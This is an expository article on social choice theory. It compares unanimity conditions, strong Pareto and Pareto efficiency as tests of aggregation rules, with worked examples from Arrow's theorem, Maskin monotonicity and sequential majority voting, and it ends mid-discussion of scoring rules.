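# Unanimity and Pareto efficiency as tests of aggregation rules

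## What is an aggregation rule, and what does it mean to test one by unanimity?

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns several people's rankings, scores or judgments into one collective result. Elections, prize juries, hiring committees and expert panels all use such rules. Social choice theory, a field that spans economics, political science, philosophy and mathematics, compares aggregation rules by their properties. One of the least disputed properties is respect for unanimity, which means that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective result should reflect that preference. Economists usually call this the Pareto principle, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), who worked out an early form of it.

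The inputs to an aggregation rule come from its evaluators. In an election the evaluators are voters, but they need not be people. The same mathematics applies when one decision-maker ranks options by several criteria and each criterion supplies a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* also lists applications to combining evidence and choosing between scientific theories. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, in the same encyclopedia, points out that "preference" is to some extent a term of art. Here, to prefer x to y means to rank x above y, for whatever reason.

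### Profiles and rules

Suppose that a committee of three has to decide where a town should build its library. The alternatives are the market, the park and the station, and the members rank them like this:

| | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | market | station | market |
| Second | park | market | station |
| Third | station | park | park |

A list like this, with one ranking from each evaluator, is called a *profile*. Evaluator 1 *strictly prefers* the market to the park. If she found the two equally good, she would be *indifferent* between them. *Weak preference* covers both cases, since someone who weakly prefers x to y thinks x is at least as good as y. Kenneth Arrow, the American economist who gave the theory its modern form, took weak preference as the basic notion in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) and wrote it x R y. Strict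 preference for x over y then means x R y but not y R x, and indifference means both x R y and y R x. Arrow assumed that each evaluator can compare any two alternatives, and that the comparisons are transitive, so that whoever weakly prefers x to y and y to z also weakly prefers x to z. Together these assumptions give a ranking from best to worst, possibly with ties. A ranking doesn't record strength of feeling, so the table doesn't show whether evaluator 2 cares a lot about the station or hardly at all.

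Three alternatives can be ranked in thirteen ways: six without ties, six with one tied pair, and one with all three tied. Three evaluators can therefore produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) uses this count to show how many cases a rule may have to cover. The rule must assign a result to every admissible profile, because a group normally adopts its rule before it knows what its members will want. Sometimes the group knows enough to exclude some profiles. If people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own slice, the rule doesn't need to cover profiles in which someone prefers a smaller slice.

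A *ranking rule*, which Arrow called a "social welfare function", produces a collective ranking of all the alternatives, while a *choice rule* produces only a winner or a set of tied winners. The Borda count is a ranking rule. With three alternatives, it gives two points for each first place, one for each second and none for each third. The market scores 5, the station 3 and the park 1, so the committee's ranking is market, station, park. Plurality voting, as it is usually used, is a choice rule. It counts first places, and the market wins with two. Any ranking rule can also be used as a choice rule by taking whatever it ranks top.

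In the formal theory, a rule is just this pairing of profiles with results. Two committees with different instructions for counting votes have the same rule if they always get the same result from the same profile.

### Applying the test

The three evaluators disagree about most things, but they all rank the market above the park. In its pairwise form, the unanimity condition requires the collective ranking to put the market above the park as well. Five of the thirteen possible collective rankings meet this requirement, because the station can come first, last or in between, or tie with either of the other sites. The condition does not determine which of the five the committee gets.

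A rule satisfies a condition only if its results are acceptable at every admissible profile, so passing at this one is not enough. Pairwise majority voting ranks x above y whenever more evaluators prefer x to y than prefer y to x. For the table above, it gives market, station, park, just as the Borda count does. If evaluator 3 instead submits park, station, market, then the market beats the park, the park beats the station, and the station beats the market, each by two to one. This is the paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, and it means that pairwise majority voting does not always produce a ranking. The rule still passes the unanimity test. At the new profile, there is no pair on which all three evaluators agree, and whenever they do all agree on a pair, the majority agrees with them.

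### The axiomatic method

Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda each studied how a particular voting method behaved. Arrow instead started from properties that a rule might reasonably have and asked which rules have them. Suzumura's *Introduction* (2002) to the *Handbook of Social Choice and Welfare* shows why checking the rules one at a time is hopeless. With two evaluators, three alternatives and no ties, each evaluator has six possible rankings, which makes 36 profiles. A rule may assign any of six collective rankings to each profile, so there are 6³⁶ ranking rules, or roughly 10²⁸.

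The rules that satisfy pairwise unanimity can be counted by hand. If the two evaluators submit the same ranking, only one collective ranking respects all their agreements. If their rankings differ by a swap of two neighbouring options, two do. If one evaluator's favourite is the other's last choice, and they agree on the order of the remaining pair, three do. If their rankings are exact opposites, they agree on nothing and all six collective rankings are allowed. For any given ranking by one evaluator, the other's six possible rankings therefore allow 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 6 results, and the product of these is 216. Since the first evaluator also has six possible rankings, the number of rules that pass is 216⁶, which equals 6¹⁸, or about a hundred trillion. This is about one in every hundred trillion of the possible rules.

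Some rules that pass the unanimity test are still very bad. For example, a rule that copies evaluator 1's ranking and ignores evaluator 2 passes, because whenever the two agree, evaluator 1's ranking is the one they share. Theorists therefore impose several conditions together. Sometimes exactly one rule satisfies them all. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats voters alike, treats the options alike, and responds positively when votes shift. In other cases no rule satisfies every condition, and the theorist has to decide which one to give up.

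Theorists call such conditions "axioms", a little unfortunately, since the word suggests self-evident truths. Arrow described his own conditions as value judgments that one could question.

### Why agreement seems decisive

Respect for unanimity seems about as safe as any value judgment. Arrow wrote in his 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, that the community should prefer one social state to another whenever each individual does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his comment that this is "not debatable", except possibly by someone who holds "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". He was writing about schemes to compensate the losers from an economic change, but the principle applies more generally. Collective choice is hard because some people get their way and others do not, so somebody has to decide whose claim matters more. When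 everyone prefers x to y, choosing x over y has no losing side. Suzumura describes respect for unanimity as what makes a rule "minimally democratic". The standard does seem minimal, since a rule that simply copies evaluator 1 meets it.

Arrow's defence fits evaluators who are expressing what they want better than it fits a panel of engineers who all judge one bridge design safer than another. The reason to follow the engineers is that their agreement is evidence, and its strength depends on whether they reached their views separately or all took them from the same senior colleague.

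### A criterion for rules, not a requirement of consent

"Unanimity" is also the name of a voting procedure under which nothing passes unless everyone consents. The German jurist Samuel von Pufendorf compared it with simple and qualified majority voting in 1672. Under this procedure, any participant can veto a proposal and keep the status quo. The unanimity criterion doesn't give anyone a veto, because it constrains the result only where the evaluators all agree. So majority voting can satisfy it even though two members of the committee can always outvote the third.

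Under the committee's original rankings, if the town already has a library at the station, a majority would move it to the market, but under the consent procedure evaluator 2 would block the move. Neither outcome violates the criterion, because the evaluators disagree about that pair of sites. The consent procedure can still violate the criterion in other cases. If the library is in the park and the only proposal is to move it to the station, evaluator 1, who likes the station least, vetoes the move. The library then stays in the park, although all three evaluators would rather have it at the market.

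Arrow was wary of the step from "a change that harms nobody is good" to "only changes that harm nobody are permissible". He saw no reason to restrict society to such changes unless one thinks the status quo sacred. His example was a tax on a single commodity. Under the usual assumptions, abolishing the tax and redistributing income could make everyone better off. Many redistributions would do this, but some people would fare better under one and others under another. Society needs a further principle to choose among them before it can act.

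### From Pareto to Arrow

Pareto was concerned with economics, not voting. He was a passionate free-trader who wanted to show, by pure economics, that free competition is best for society. His first demonstration, in 1894, added together the satisfactions of different people. The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that these are not quantities of the same kind and so cannot be added. Mornati (2013), in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*, follows his attempts to get around the objection. Pareto first expressed each person's gain or loss as an amount of a single good, and asked whether the gainers could compensate the losers. By 1902 he had reached his definitive criterion. In his *Manual* of 1906, society is at its maximum in a position from which any small movement benefits some people and harms others. One can recognise such a position without weighing one person's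 gain against another's loss. But the criterion did not give Pareto the conclusion he had hoped for, because he found that pure economics could not settle whether competition with private property or collectivism was the better way to reach the maximum.

Later economists called such positions "Pareto-optimal". *Pareto-optimality or Pareto-efficiency*, a survey of some 10,000 publications, found that "Pareto-efficiency" has gradually replaced the older term since the 1970s. The survey interprets this as a sign that economists who use the criterion now present their work as description, no longer as a judgment about what is good.

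The Pareto principle became central to economics in the 1930s. Until then welfare economics, above all in the work of Arthur Pigou, had assumed that different people's utilities could be added up. Lionel Robbins argued that comparisons of utility between people have no objective validity, and economists looked for foundations that did not need them. Under Pareto's principle, which was already available, a change is good if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. But as Suzumura notes, almost every real policy favours some people at the expense of others, so the principle alone can hardly ever determine whether a policy is good.

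Abram Bergson in 1938, and then Paul Samuelson in 1947, made the principle part of a ranking of all possible states of the economy. The ranking expresses some ethical view, no matter whose, and they left the choice of that view to ethics. In Bergson's version, respect for individual preferences meant that if everybody but one person is indifferent between two states, the community ranks them as that person does. Samuelson, in *Bergsonian welfare economics*, dated the start of the whole subject to Bergson's article.

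Bergson and Samuelson took people's tastes as given and considered one ranking of social states. Arrow considered the rule that produces such a ranking from whatever tastes people turn out to have. The economist Ian Little objected that if tastes change, we may expect a new social ranking but have no reason to demand that it bear any particular relation to the old one. Samuelson proposed moving Arrow's result from economics to politics. Little's objection, if sound, counts against conditions that tie the ranking at one profile of tastes to the ranking at another, but not against the unanimity condition, which we can check one profile at a time.

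In his 1950 article, Arrow derived unanimity from three other assumptions: moving an option up in people's rankings never counts against it, the collective comparison of two options depends only on how people compare those two, and the rule does not fix any comparison in advance. Because the rule does not fix the comparison of x and y in advance, x must come out above y at some profile. If x is then moved to the top of everyone's ranking, it still comes out above y. Everyone now prefers x to y, and since nothing else about their rankings affects this comparison, x must come out above y at every profile where everyone prefers it. In the 1963 revised edition of his book, Arrow made respect for unanimity a condition in its own right, one of four that no ranking rule can satisfy together when there are three or more alternatives.

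## How do group unanimity, pairwise unanimity and Pareto efficiency differ?

Arrow's 1963 condition applies to one pair of options at a time, however much the evaluators disagree about the rest. Other authors use "unanimity" for conditions that apply only when the evaluators agree on a whole ranking, or only when they agree on a favourite. Those conditions are much easier to meet, and a rule can satisfy them and still choose an option that everybody ranks last.

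### Agreement on a ranking

Let Rᵢ be the ranking that evaluator i submits. As before, x Rᵢ y means that evaluator i weakly prefers x to y. Strict preference is x Pᵢ y and indifference is x Iᵢ y. Without a subscript, the same letters stand for the collective ranking. The main conditions on ranking rules are then:

- *Group unanimity*: if every evaluator submits the same ranking, the collective ranking is that ranking.
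- *Pairwise unanimity*: if x Pᵢ y for every evaluator i, then x P y.
- *Strong Pareto*: if x Rᵢ y for every evaluator i, and x Pᵢ y for at least one of them, then x P y.
- *Pareto indifference*: if x Iᵢ y for every evaluator i, then x I y.

If nobody submits ties, pairwise unanimity implies group unanimity. Suppose all the evaluators submit the ranking a, b, c. They all prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, so pairwise unanimity requires the collective ranking to order each pair the same way. Only the ranking a, b, c does this. The same argument works for any number of options, because a ranking without ties is determined by its strict pairwise comparisons.

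If two evaluators both rank a and b level, with c last, pairwise unanimity requires a and b to come above c but does not require them to be tied. A rule that breaks all ties alphabetically would return a, b, c, which neither evaluator submitted. To recover the shared ranking, ties included, the rule must also satisfy Pareto indifference.

Group unanimity does not imply pairwise unanimity. For example, a rule that returns the shared ranking when there is one, and otherwise returns c, b, a, satisfies group unanimity. But if evaluator 1 submits a, b, c and evaluator 2 submits b, a, c, the rule ranks c first even though both evaluators ranked it last.

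With two evaluators and three options without ties, group unanimity is much weaker than pairwise unanimity. Group unanimity fixes the result at the six profiles where the two rankings coincide and allows any of six results at each of the other thirty, so 6³⁰ rules satisfy it. Only 6¹⁸ of these, or about one in two billion, also satisfy pairwise unanimity.

*On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) uses both names, but its group unanimity covers more cases. Suppose the papers submitted to a conference fall into two sets, and every reviewer ranks the papers she has read from the first set above those she has read from the second. The final ranking must then put a paper from the first set above one from the second whenever some reviewer has compared the two. The reviewers don't have to agree about the order within either set. A rule that is group unanimous in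 this sense must put a and b above c when given the rankings a, b, c and b, a, c.

The group unanimity of Xu and colleagues is still weaker than pairwise unanimity. Suppose one reviewer ranks three papers a, b, c from best to worst, and another ranks them b, c, a. Both put b above c, so pairwise unanimity requires the combined ranking to do the same. But the papers can't be divided into a better and a worse set that fits both rankings, so group unanimity doesn't apply.

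Xu and colleagues wanted a procedure in which no reviewer can affect the position of a paper in which she has a conflict of interest, such as her own. They found one that also satisfies their group unanimity condition, provided the organisers can split the reviewers and papers into two suitably sized groups with no conflicts between them. The procedure draws an arrow from each paper to the next one down in every reviewer's ranking, gathers papers that lie on a common loop into a cluster, and then orders the clusters along the arrows. If two reviewers rank three papers a, b, c and b, c, a, the arrows run from a to b to c and back to a, so all three papers are in one cluster. Within a cluster the organisers may use any ordering method they like, including one that puts c above b even though both reviewers ranked b above c. Xu and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions about who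 wrote which papers, no procedure can combine this protection against manipulation with pairwise unanimity.

### When some evaluators are indifferent

Pairwise unanimity does not apply to a pair of options if any evaluator is indifferent between them. Suppose evaluator 1 prefers x to y and evaluator 2 finds them equally good. A rule can then rank y above x without violating pairwise unanimity, but strong Pareto requires it to rank x above y. Strong Pareto is the usual form of the Pareto principle in economics, and Bergson's version is a special case of it.

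*Logic and Social Choice Theory* (Endriss, 2011) also gives Pareto's principle in the strong form, and notes that it reduces to pairwise unanimity when rankings have no ties, because if nobody prefers y to x, everybody must then prefer x to y.

A rule that copies evaluator 2's ranking, including ties, satisfies pairwise unanimity, as does any rule that copies one evaluator. But it violates strong Pareto because it ranks x and y equally in the case above. Letting evaluator 1 break evaluator 2's ties fixes this. If neither evaluator prefers y to x and at least one prefers x, the revised rule ranks x above y, either because evaluator 2 prefers x or because evaluator 2 is indifferent and evaluator 1 breaks the tie in favor of x.

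Strong Pareto doesn't imply Pareto indifference. If the repaired rule also breaks remaining ties alphabetically, it still satisfies strong Pareto, but it ranks x above y when both evaluators are indifferent between them. A rule that declares all options equal at every profile satisfies Pareto indifference and none of the other conditions. *Arrovian juntas* distinguishes "unanimity", "strict unanimity" and "strong unanimity" for rankings with ties. It uses the requirement that if everyone finds a at least as good as b, the collective ranking must place a at least as high as b. This also covers indifference, because when everyone is indifferent the requirement applies in both directions and a and b are ranked equal.

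Whether to require strong Pareto depends on what indifference means. If people are indifferent because they have nothing at stake, it seems right to leave the decision to people who have something at stake. But on a panel of four engineers, three may be indifferent between two designs because they examined both carefully and found them equally safe. Strong Pareto then lets the fourth engineer's opinion alone settle the ranking.

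### How independence closes the gap for rankings

Authors use these names inconsistently. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, calls group unanimity "unanimity". *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (2009) calls it the "Weak Pareto Principle", but in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy "Weak Pareto" means pairwise unanimity. All three works state Arrow's theorem correctly with their own version of the condition, because the theorem also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which makes the two versions equivalent.

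Arrow's 1950 derivation of unanimity already used independence. Independence means that if each evaluator ranks x and y the same way in both of two profiles, then the two collective rankings also rank x and y the same way.

Suppose that a rule satisfies group unanimity and independence, and that at some profile everyone strictly prefers x to y. Consider a second profile at which every evaluator submits the same ranking, with x above y. By group unanimity, that ranking is also the collective ranking at the second profile, so x is collectively ranked above y. Each evaluator compares x and y in the same way at both profiles, so by independence x must also be collectively ranked above y at the original profile. The rule therefore satisfies pairwise unanimity.

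If evaluator 1 ranks the options a, b, c and evaluator 2 ranks them b, c, a, they agree only that b is better than c. If evaluator 2 then switches to a, b, c, both rankings are the same, so the collective ranking is also a, b, c, with b above c. Evaluator 2 moved a but kept b above c, so the rule already put b above c before the switch.

Naor's *Lecture 9* states this result as a separate claim before the proof of Arrow's theorem. The proof in Nisan's chapter relies on the result without stating it. One step inserts an option c just above a in every ranking and concludes from unanimity that c is above a in the combined ranking. The individual rankings may otherwise differ at that point, so group unanimity alone wouldn't justify the conclusion.

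The rule that falls back on c, b, a necessarily violates independence. When both evaluators submit a, b, c, the rule ranks a above c. If evaluator 2 switches to b, a, c, both evaluators still rank a above c, but the rule now ranks c above a.

The argument also needs the profile of identical rankings to be admissible. Arrow's assumption of an *unrestricted domain*, under which the rule must accept every possible profile, guarantees this. The proof needs only a weaker assumption, but it does need one of this kind. In the pie example, suppose there are only two people, each of whom cares only about their own slice. They never submit the same ranking, since one likes best what the other likes least, so every rule trivially satisfies group unanimity. But if pie can be thrown away, both prefer getting half each to getting a third each and wasting the rest. Now take a rule that always ranks divisions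 by how much pie they waste, with the most wasteful first. It ignores preferences, so it satisfies independence as well as group unanimity, yet it always ranks a third each above half each, contrary to both people's preferences.

### Agreement on a winner

A choice rule satisfies group unanimity if it selects only a whenever every evaluator strictly prefers a to each of the other options. Demuynck's *Lecture 2* (2026) and *Settling the Score* (2023) both call this condition "Unanimity", and *Settling the Score* also introduces a counterpart for evaluators who give scores.

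Pareto efficiency is primarily a property of outcomes. An option x *Pareto-dominates* y at a profile if every evaluator strictly prefers x to y, and an outcome is efficient if no option dominates it. A choice rule is efficient if it never selects a dominated option, even as one of several tied winners. Kelly (2018), in *Characterization of the Pareto Social Choice Correspondence*, calls this the "Pareto condition". Kelly repeatedly uses the simplest rule that fails it, which makes all options tie at every profile.

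An option is dominated only if everyone prefers the same alternative to it. Suppose evaluator 1 ranks a, y, b and evaluator 2 ranks b, y, a, from best to worst. Evaluator 1 prefers only a to y, and evaluator 2 prefers only b, so nothing dominates y and a rule can select it without violating Pareto efficiency.

An efficient choice rule elects shared favourites. When everyone ranks *a* first, *a* dominates every other option, so the rule can't select any of the others. A choice rule always selects something, so it must select *a*.

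The converse fails here too. Let a rule elect the shared favourite if there is one, and otherwise elect c. At the profile

| | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | a | b |
| Second | b | a |
| Third | c | c |

there is no shared favourite, so the rule elects c, which both evaluators rank last. The rule may look contrived, but a board that replaces its chair only by unanimous nomination follows it exactly. Here c is the sitting chair. Both members want c gone, and c stays because they can't agree on a successor.

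A rule can also fail in much rarer cases. One of Kelly's examples selects exactly the undominated options, except when all the evaluators have the same first choice and the same second choice. It then treats those two options as tied, although everyone prefers the first to the second.

A ranking rule that satisfies pairwise unanimity always puts an efficient option at the top, because anything that dominates an option also ranks above it. But a rule can choose an efficient winner and still misplace the options below it. If both evaluators submit a, b, c, the collective ranking a, c, b has an efficient winner but violates both pairwise and group unanimity. Naor uses "Pareto efficient" for the condition on the whole ranking, not just the winner, as do Xu and colleagues.

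### How Maskin monotonicity closes the gap for winners

For choice rules, *Maskin monotonicity* takes the place of the independence assumption. Suppose a rule selects x, and the evaluators then revise their rankings without anyone raising another option above x. Maskin monotonicity requires that the rule still select x, however the evaluators otherwise reorder the other options. *The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness* (Klaus and Bochet, 2011) defines it through the "lower contour set" of x, which contains the options that an evaluator considers no better than x. If a rule F selects x at the profile (R₁, …, Rₙ), and every evaluator's lower contour set of x in the new ranking R′ᵢ includes everything in the old one, then F also selects x at (R′₁, …, R′ₙ).

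Ordinary monotonicity is a much weaker requirement. As described in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (2010), it requires a winning option to keep winning when it gains ground on another option, whereas Maskin monotonicity requires a winning option to keep winning when any other option loses ground. Plurality voting satisfies ordinary monotonicity but not Maskin monotonicity. Suppose that three voters submit a, b, c, two submit b, c, a and two submit c, b, a. Option a wins with three first places. If the two supporters of c then move it below b, b wins with four first places. The only change is that c has lost ground to b. No option has moved past a, which those two voters ranked last both times.

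The plurality result isn't obviously wrong here, since four of the seven voters now put b first. Maskin monotonicity would still require a to be among the winners. *Unequivocal Majority and Maskin-Monotonicity* (Amorós 2008) nevertheless defends the condition as desirable in itself, arguing that an option should stop winning only if it has become less attractive to someone.

Monotonicity became prominent through Eric Maskin's work in the 1970s on a different problem. A planner who doesn't know people's preferences can try to design a game whose equilibria produce exactly the outcomes that some choice rule would select. Maskin showed that this can work only if the rule is monotonic. At an equilibrium with outcome x, no player can get anything she likes better than x by changing her own move, so every outcome she can reach this way lies in her lower contour set of x. If preferences change but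 no outcome leaves any player's lower contour set of x, no player gains a reason to deviate. The equilibrium therefore survives, and x must still be one of the rule's outcomes.

A rule that satisfies Maskin monotonicity and elects shared favourites is also efficient. Suppose instead that it selects y at a profile where everyone strictly prefers x to y. If we move x to the top of every ranking and keep the other options in the same order, x becomes everyone's favourite, so the rule must select only x. But x was already above y in every ranking, so the change hasn't moved anything past y, and by Maskin monotonicity the rule must still select y. This is a contradiction, so the rule can't have selected y at the original profile.

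The rule that keeps the board's chair in place fails at this step. If the second member moves a to the top of her ranking, both members submit a, b, c and the post goes to a, even though no candidate has overtaken c, who was already last in both rankings.

Amorós proves a more general form of the result. If a rule is Maskin monotonic, and k evaluators who share a favourite can always make it the sole winner, then the rule never selects an option when k evaluators all prefer the same other option to it. Efficiency is the case in which k is the size of the whole group.

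### Weaker starting points

Demuynck uses the same lifting argument but starts from *strategy-proofness*, which means that no evaluator can get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking. Strategy-proofness implies Maskin monotonicity for rules that always select a single winner, provided rankings have no ties. Suppose that a wins, but that b wins after one evaluator changes her ranking without raising anything past a. If she ranked b above a before the change, she could have gained by submitting the new ranking earlier. If she ranked a above b, she still does, so she could gain now by going back to the old ranking. Strategy-proofness rules out both cases, so a must still win. When several evaluators change their rankings, the argument applies to them one at a time.

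Endriss shows that for single-winner rules, efficiency follows from Maskin monotonicity, which he calls "strong monotonicity", as long as every option wins at some profile. We don't need to assume that shared favourites win, because this follows from the same conditions. If x wins at some profile, it must also win wherever everyone puts it first, since no option is above it there. The lifting argument then gives efficiency. The result doesn't extend to rules that allow ties. The rule under which all options always tie is Maskin monotonic, and every option is among its winners, but it selects dominated options whenever there are any.

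As with independence, the argument works only if the rearranged profile is admissible. Klaus and Bochet discuss preferences over the location of a public facility on a street, where each person has an ideal spot and likes other places less the further away they are in either direction. Suppose the possible sites are a, b, c and d, in that order along the street. Someone whose ideal site is a ranks them a, b, c, d. Lifting c to the top gives c, a, b, d, which is not admissible because b lies between a and c. In this example, we can use c, b, a, d instead. No site has moved past d, so if everyone prefers c to d, the proof that d can't win still works.

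A deeper problem arises when rankings may contain ties. An option can then be called inefficient if some other option is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. Amorós shows that no Maskin monotonic rule is efficient in this stronger sense. Suppose there are two options, a and b, and two evaluators, and that evaluator 1 prefers a while evaluator 2 prefers b. If the rule selects a and evaluator 1 then becomes indifferent, Maskin monotonicity requires the rule to keep a among its winners, because she still finds a at least as good as b. But a is now inefficient in the stronger sense, because b is better for evaluator 2 and no worse for evaluator 1. If the rule selects b, the same argument applies with the roles reversed. The rule must select a or b, so it can't satisfy both conditions. This conflict doesn't arise with the weaker sense of efficiency, under which an option is inefficient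 only if some other option is strictly better for everyone.

### What the extra assumptions cost

Both results depend on assumptions that few rules satisfy. With three or more options and an unrestricted domain, Arrow's theorem implies that a ranking rule with group unanimity and independence must be a dictatorship. For single-winner rules, the corresponding result is the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023) states that, with at least three options, any rule that is "weakly unanimous" and Maskin monotonic is a dictatorship. "Weakly unanimous" is another name for a condition in this family.

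A rule that allows ties can be efficient and Maskin monotonic without guaranteeing any evaluator that her favourite will be among the winners. Amorós gives an example for three or more evaluators and three or more options, with no ties in the rankings. It selects every option that at least one evaluator ranks first, unless all the other evaluators rank that option last.

Ordinary voting rules are not dictatorships, so one can't infer that they are efficient just because they elect everyone's shared favourite whenever there is one. One has to check each rule directly. Some are efficient. Plurality voting, for example, never elects a dominated option when nobody submits ties, because its winner is always someone's favourite.

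| If a rule satisfies | then it also satisfies | provided that |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | Pairwise unanimity | (nothing further) |
| Pairwise unanimity | Strong Pareto | rankings have no ties |
| Pairwise unanimity | Group unanimity for rankings | rankings have no ties, or Pareto indifference holds |
| Group unanimity for rankings | Pairwise unanimity | independence and an unrestricted domain |
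| Pairwise unanimity | Efficiency of its top option | (nothing further) |
| Efficiency | Election of shared favourites | (nothing further) |
| Election of shared favourites | Efficiency, in the weaker sense if there are ties | Maskin monotonicity and an unrestricted domain |
| Every option wins at some profile | Election of shared favourites | Maskin monotonicity and a single winner |

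## Which voting rules can choose an option that everyone likes less than another?

Most well-known voting rules never elect a dominated option when voters rank the options without ties. The most important exception is *sequential majority voting*, which also goes by other names, including "successive elimination". It is common in parliaments choosing among several versions of a bill, according to Felsenthal (2010) in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*. Members take a majority vote between two versions, put the winner against a third, and continue until they have considered every version. The final winner can be a version that every member likes less than one they rejected earlier.

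### How a series of majority votes goes wrong

Suppose three voters rank four options like this:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | b | c | a |
| Second | a | b | d |
| Third | d | a | c |
| Fourth | c | d | b |

They vote on a against b, then on the winner against c, then on that winner against d:

1. b beats a, because voters 1 and 2 prefer it.
2. c beats b, because voters 2 and 3 prefer it.
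3. d beats c, because voters 1 and 3 prefer it.

So d wins, although all three voters prefer a to d. They never vote on that pair, because a was eliminated in the first round. Brams and Fishburn (2002), in *Voting Procedures*, give an example with the same three rankings but thirteen voters. They call the failure the "dominated candidate paradox" and credit it to a 1974 article by Fishburn.

Rankings like these can easily arise when people divide money. Suppose the three voters have £100 and each cares only about their own share:

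| Division | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | £30 | £30 | £40 | £100 |
| b | £40 | £40 | £20 | £100 |
| c | £20 | £50 | £30 | £100 |
| d | £21 | £0 | £31 | £52 |

The first three divisions come, in smaller units, from Miller (2015). *Complexities of Majority Voting* uses them to show that majority preferences can form a cycle: b beats a, c beats b, and a beats c. The fourth division, d, wastes £48 but gives voters 1 and 3 a pound more than c does, so they vote for it in the last round. The group ends up with d, and everyone gets less than under a.

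The group chooses b over a, c over b and d over c, but no voter agrees with all three choices. Voter 3 loses the first vote, voter 1 the second and voter 2 the third. A voter who agreed with all three would also prefer d to a, so d would not be dominated. A dominated option can therefore win only if every voter loses at least one of the votes that lead from the better option to the worse one.

This is why the failure needs at least four options when no votes are tied. With three options, only two votes can lead from the better option to the worse one, and any two majorities have a member in common. If votes can tie, three options are enough. Suppose one voter ranks the options c, a, b, another ranks them b, c, a, and the chair breaks ties alphabetically. The vote between b and c is tied, so b goes through. The vote between b and a is also tied, so a wins, although both voters prefer c.

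A long enough series of votes can elect an option that everyone likes less than another, even if a large majority decides each vote. *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) describes ten voters and ten options, where each voter's ranking is the previous voter's with the last option moved to the top. Whichever option wins, nine of the ten voters prefer the same other option. If one voter leaves, one of these nine-to-one preferences becomes unanimous. If the votes are held in the right order, the remaining nine voters will then elect the option they all like less, through nine votes that each end eight to one. The three-voter example is a smaller version of this pattern with one voter missing. That fourth voter would rank the options d, c, b, a, and would be the only one to prefer d to a.

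The outcome also depends on the order of the votes. Four options can come up in twelve orders, if we ignore which of the first two is named first. With the three rankings above, b wins in five of these orders, a and c in three each, and d in one.

In Felsenthal's own example, some voters would get a better result by not voting. Three voters rank the options a, b, c, d, two rank them c, a, b, d, one ranks them c, d, a, b, and five rank them d, a, b, c. In the first vote d beats a by six to five, then c beats d by six to five, and then b beats c by eight to three. So b wins, although all eleven voters prefer a to b. If two of the five voters who rank d first had not voted, a would have beaten every other option and won, which those two would have preferred.

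So far the voters have voted for the option they prefer at each stage. In the three-voter example, voter 2 could do better by looking ahead. She likes c best, but if c wins the second vote it will lose to d, her last choice. If she votes for b instead, b wins that vote and then beats d. Brams and Fishburn analyse the case in which all voters know each other's rankings and reason back from the final vote in this way. The winner is then b, which no option dominates.

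### The top cycle and the uncovered set

Sequential majority voting compares only some of the pairs. If the three voters compare every pair, a beats c and d, b beats a and d, c beats only b, and d beats only c. No option beats all the others, so there is no *Condorcet winner*, and a rule based on majority comparisons needs some other way to choose.

One proposal is the *top cycle*, the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. Here b beats a, c beats b, d beats c, and a beats d, so the top cycle contains all four options, including the dominated one. Sequential majority voting always picks its winner from the top cycle when there are no ties, because once a member of the top cycle is put to a vote, only another member can beat it.

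An option in the top cycle can reach every other option through a chain of majority victories, however long. The dominated option d reaches a in three steps, because d beats c, c beats b, and b beats a. A stricter proposal, the *uncovered set*, allows at most two steps. Two steps can't lead from a dominated option to one that dominates it, because some voter would belong to both majorities and would therefore prefer the dominated option.

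Under the usual definition, x *covers* y if x beats y and also beats everything that y beats. The uncovered set contains the options that no other option covers. Miller gives a short proof that it never contains a dominated option. Suppose everyone prefers x to y, and y beats some third option z. Everyone in the majority that prefers y to z also prefers x to y, and therefore x to z, so x beats z too. Since this holds for every z that y beats, x covers y. In the three-voter example, d beats only c, with the support of voters 1 and 3. Both also prefer a to c, so a covers d. The uncovered set contains a, b and c.

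The converse isn't true, because x can cover y without everyone preferring x. But a rule that uses only which option beats which has no information about whether the preference is unanimous. Brandt and colleagues report that, among rules of this kind that treat the options alike, the efficient ones are exactly those that always choose from the uncovered set. If such a rule sometimes selects a covered option, some rankings produce the same majority results and make that option dominated. A rule that uses the full rankings could select every undominated option, although this often leaves many options tied.

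For this reason, Copeland's rule, which elects the option that beats the most others, can't choose an option that everyone likes less than another. If x covers y, then x beats y and everything that y beats, so y can't have the highest score. In the three-voter example, a and b tie under Copeland's rule with two victories each.

If a group is choosing one option from a list in this way, foresight of the kind that Brams and Fishburn describe also guarantees an uncovered winner, whatever the order of the votes. But foresight can make the outcome worse when a group decides several issues one after another. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains* describes a case in which almost every other combination of decisions dominates the winning one.

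### Points and eliminations

The Borda count belongs to a family called *scoring rules*, which give each option points for its place in each voter's ranking and add them up. If each place is worth strictly more points than the next, the rule never elects a dominated option. When everyone prefers x to y, x gets more points than y from every voter, so its total is higher. x therefore also ranks strictly above y in the full ranking by total points, so these rules satisfy pairwise unanimity.

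The proof fails if two places earn the same number of points. In that case, x still gets at least as many points as y from every voter, so y can never win alone. But the two can tie for first place. *Anti-plurality* gives one point for every place except the last, so it elects the option with the fewest last places. Consider this profile, which Felsenthal uses to make a point about a different rule:

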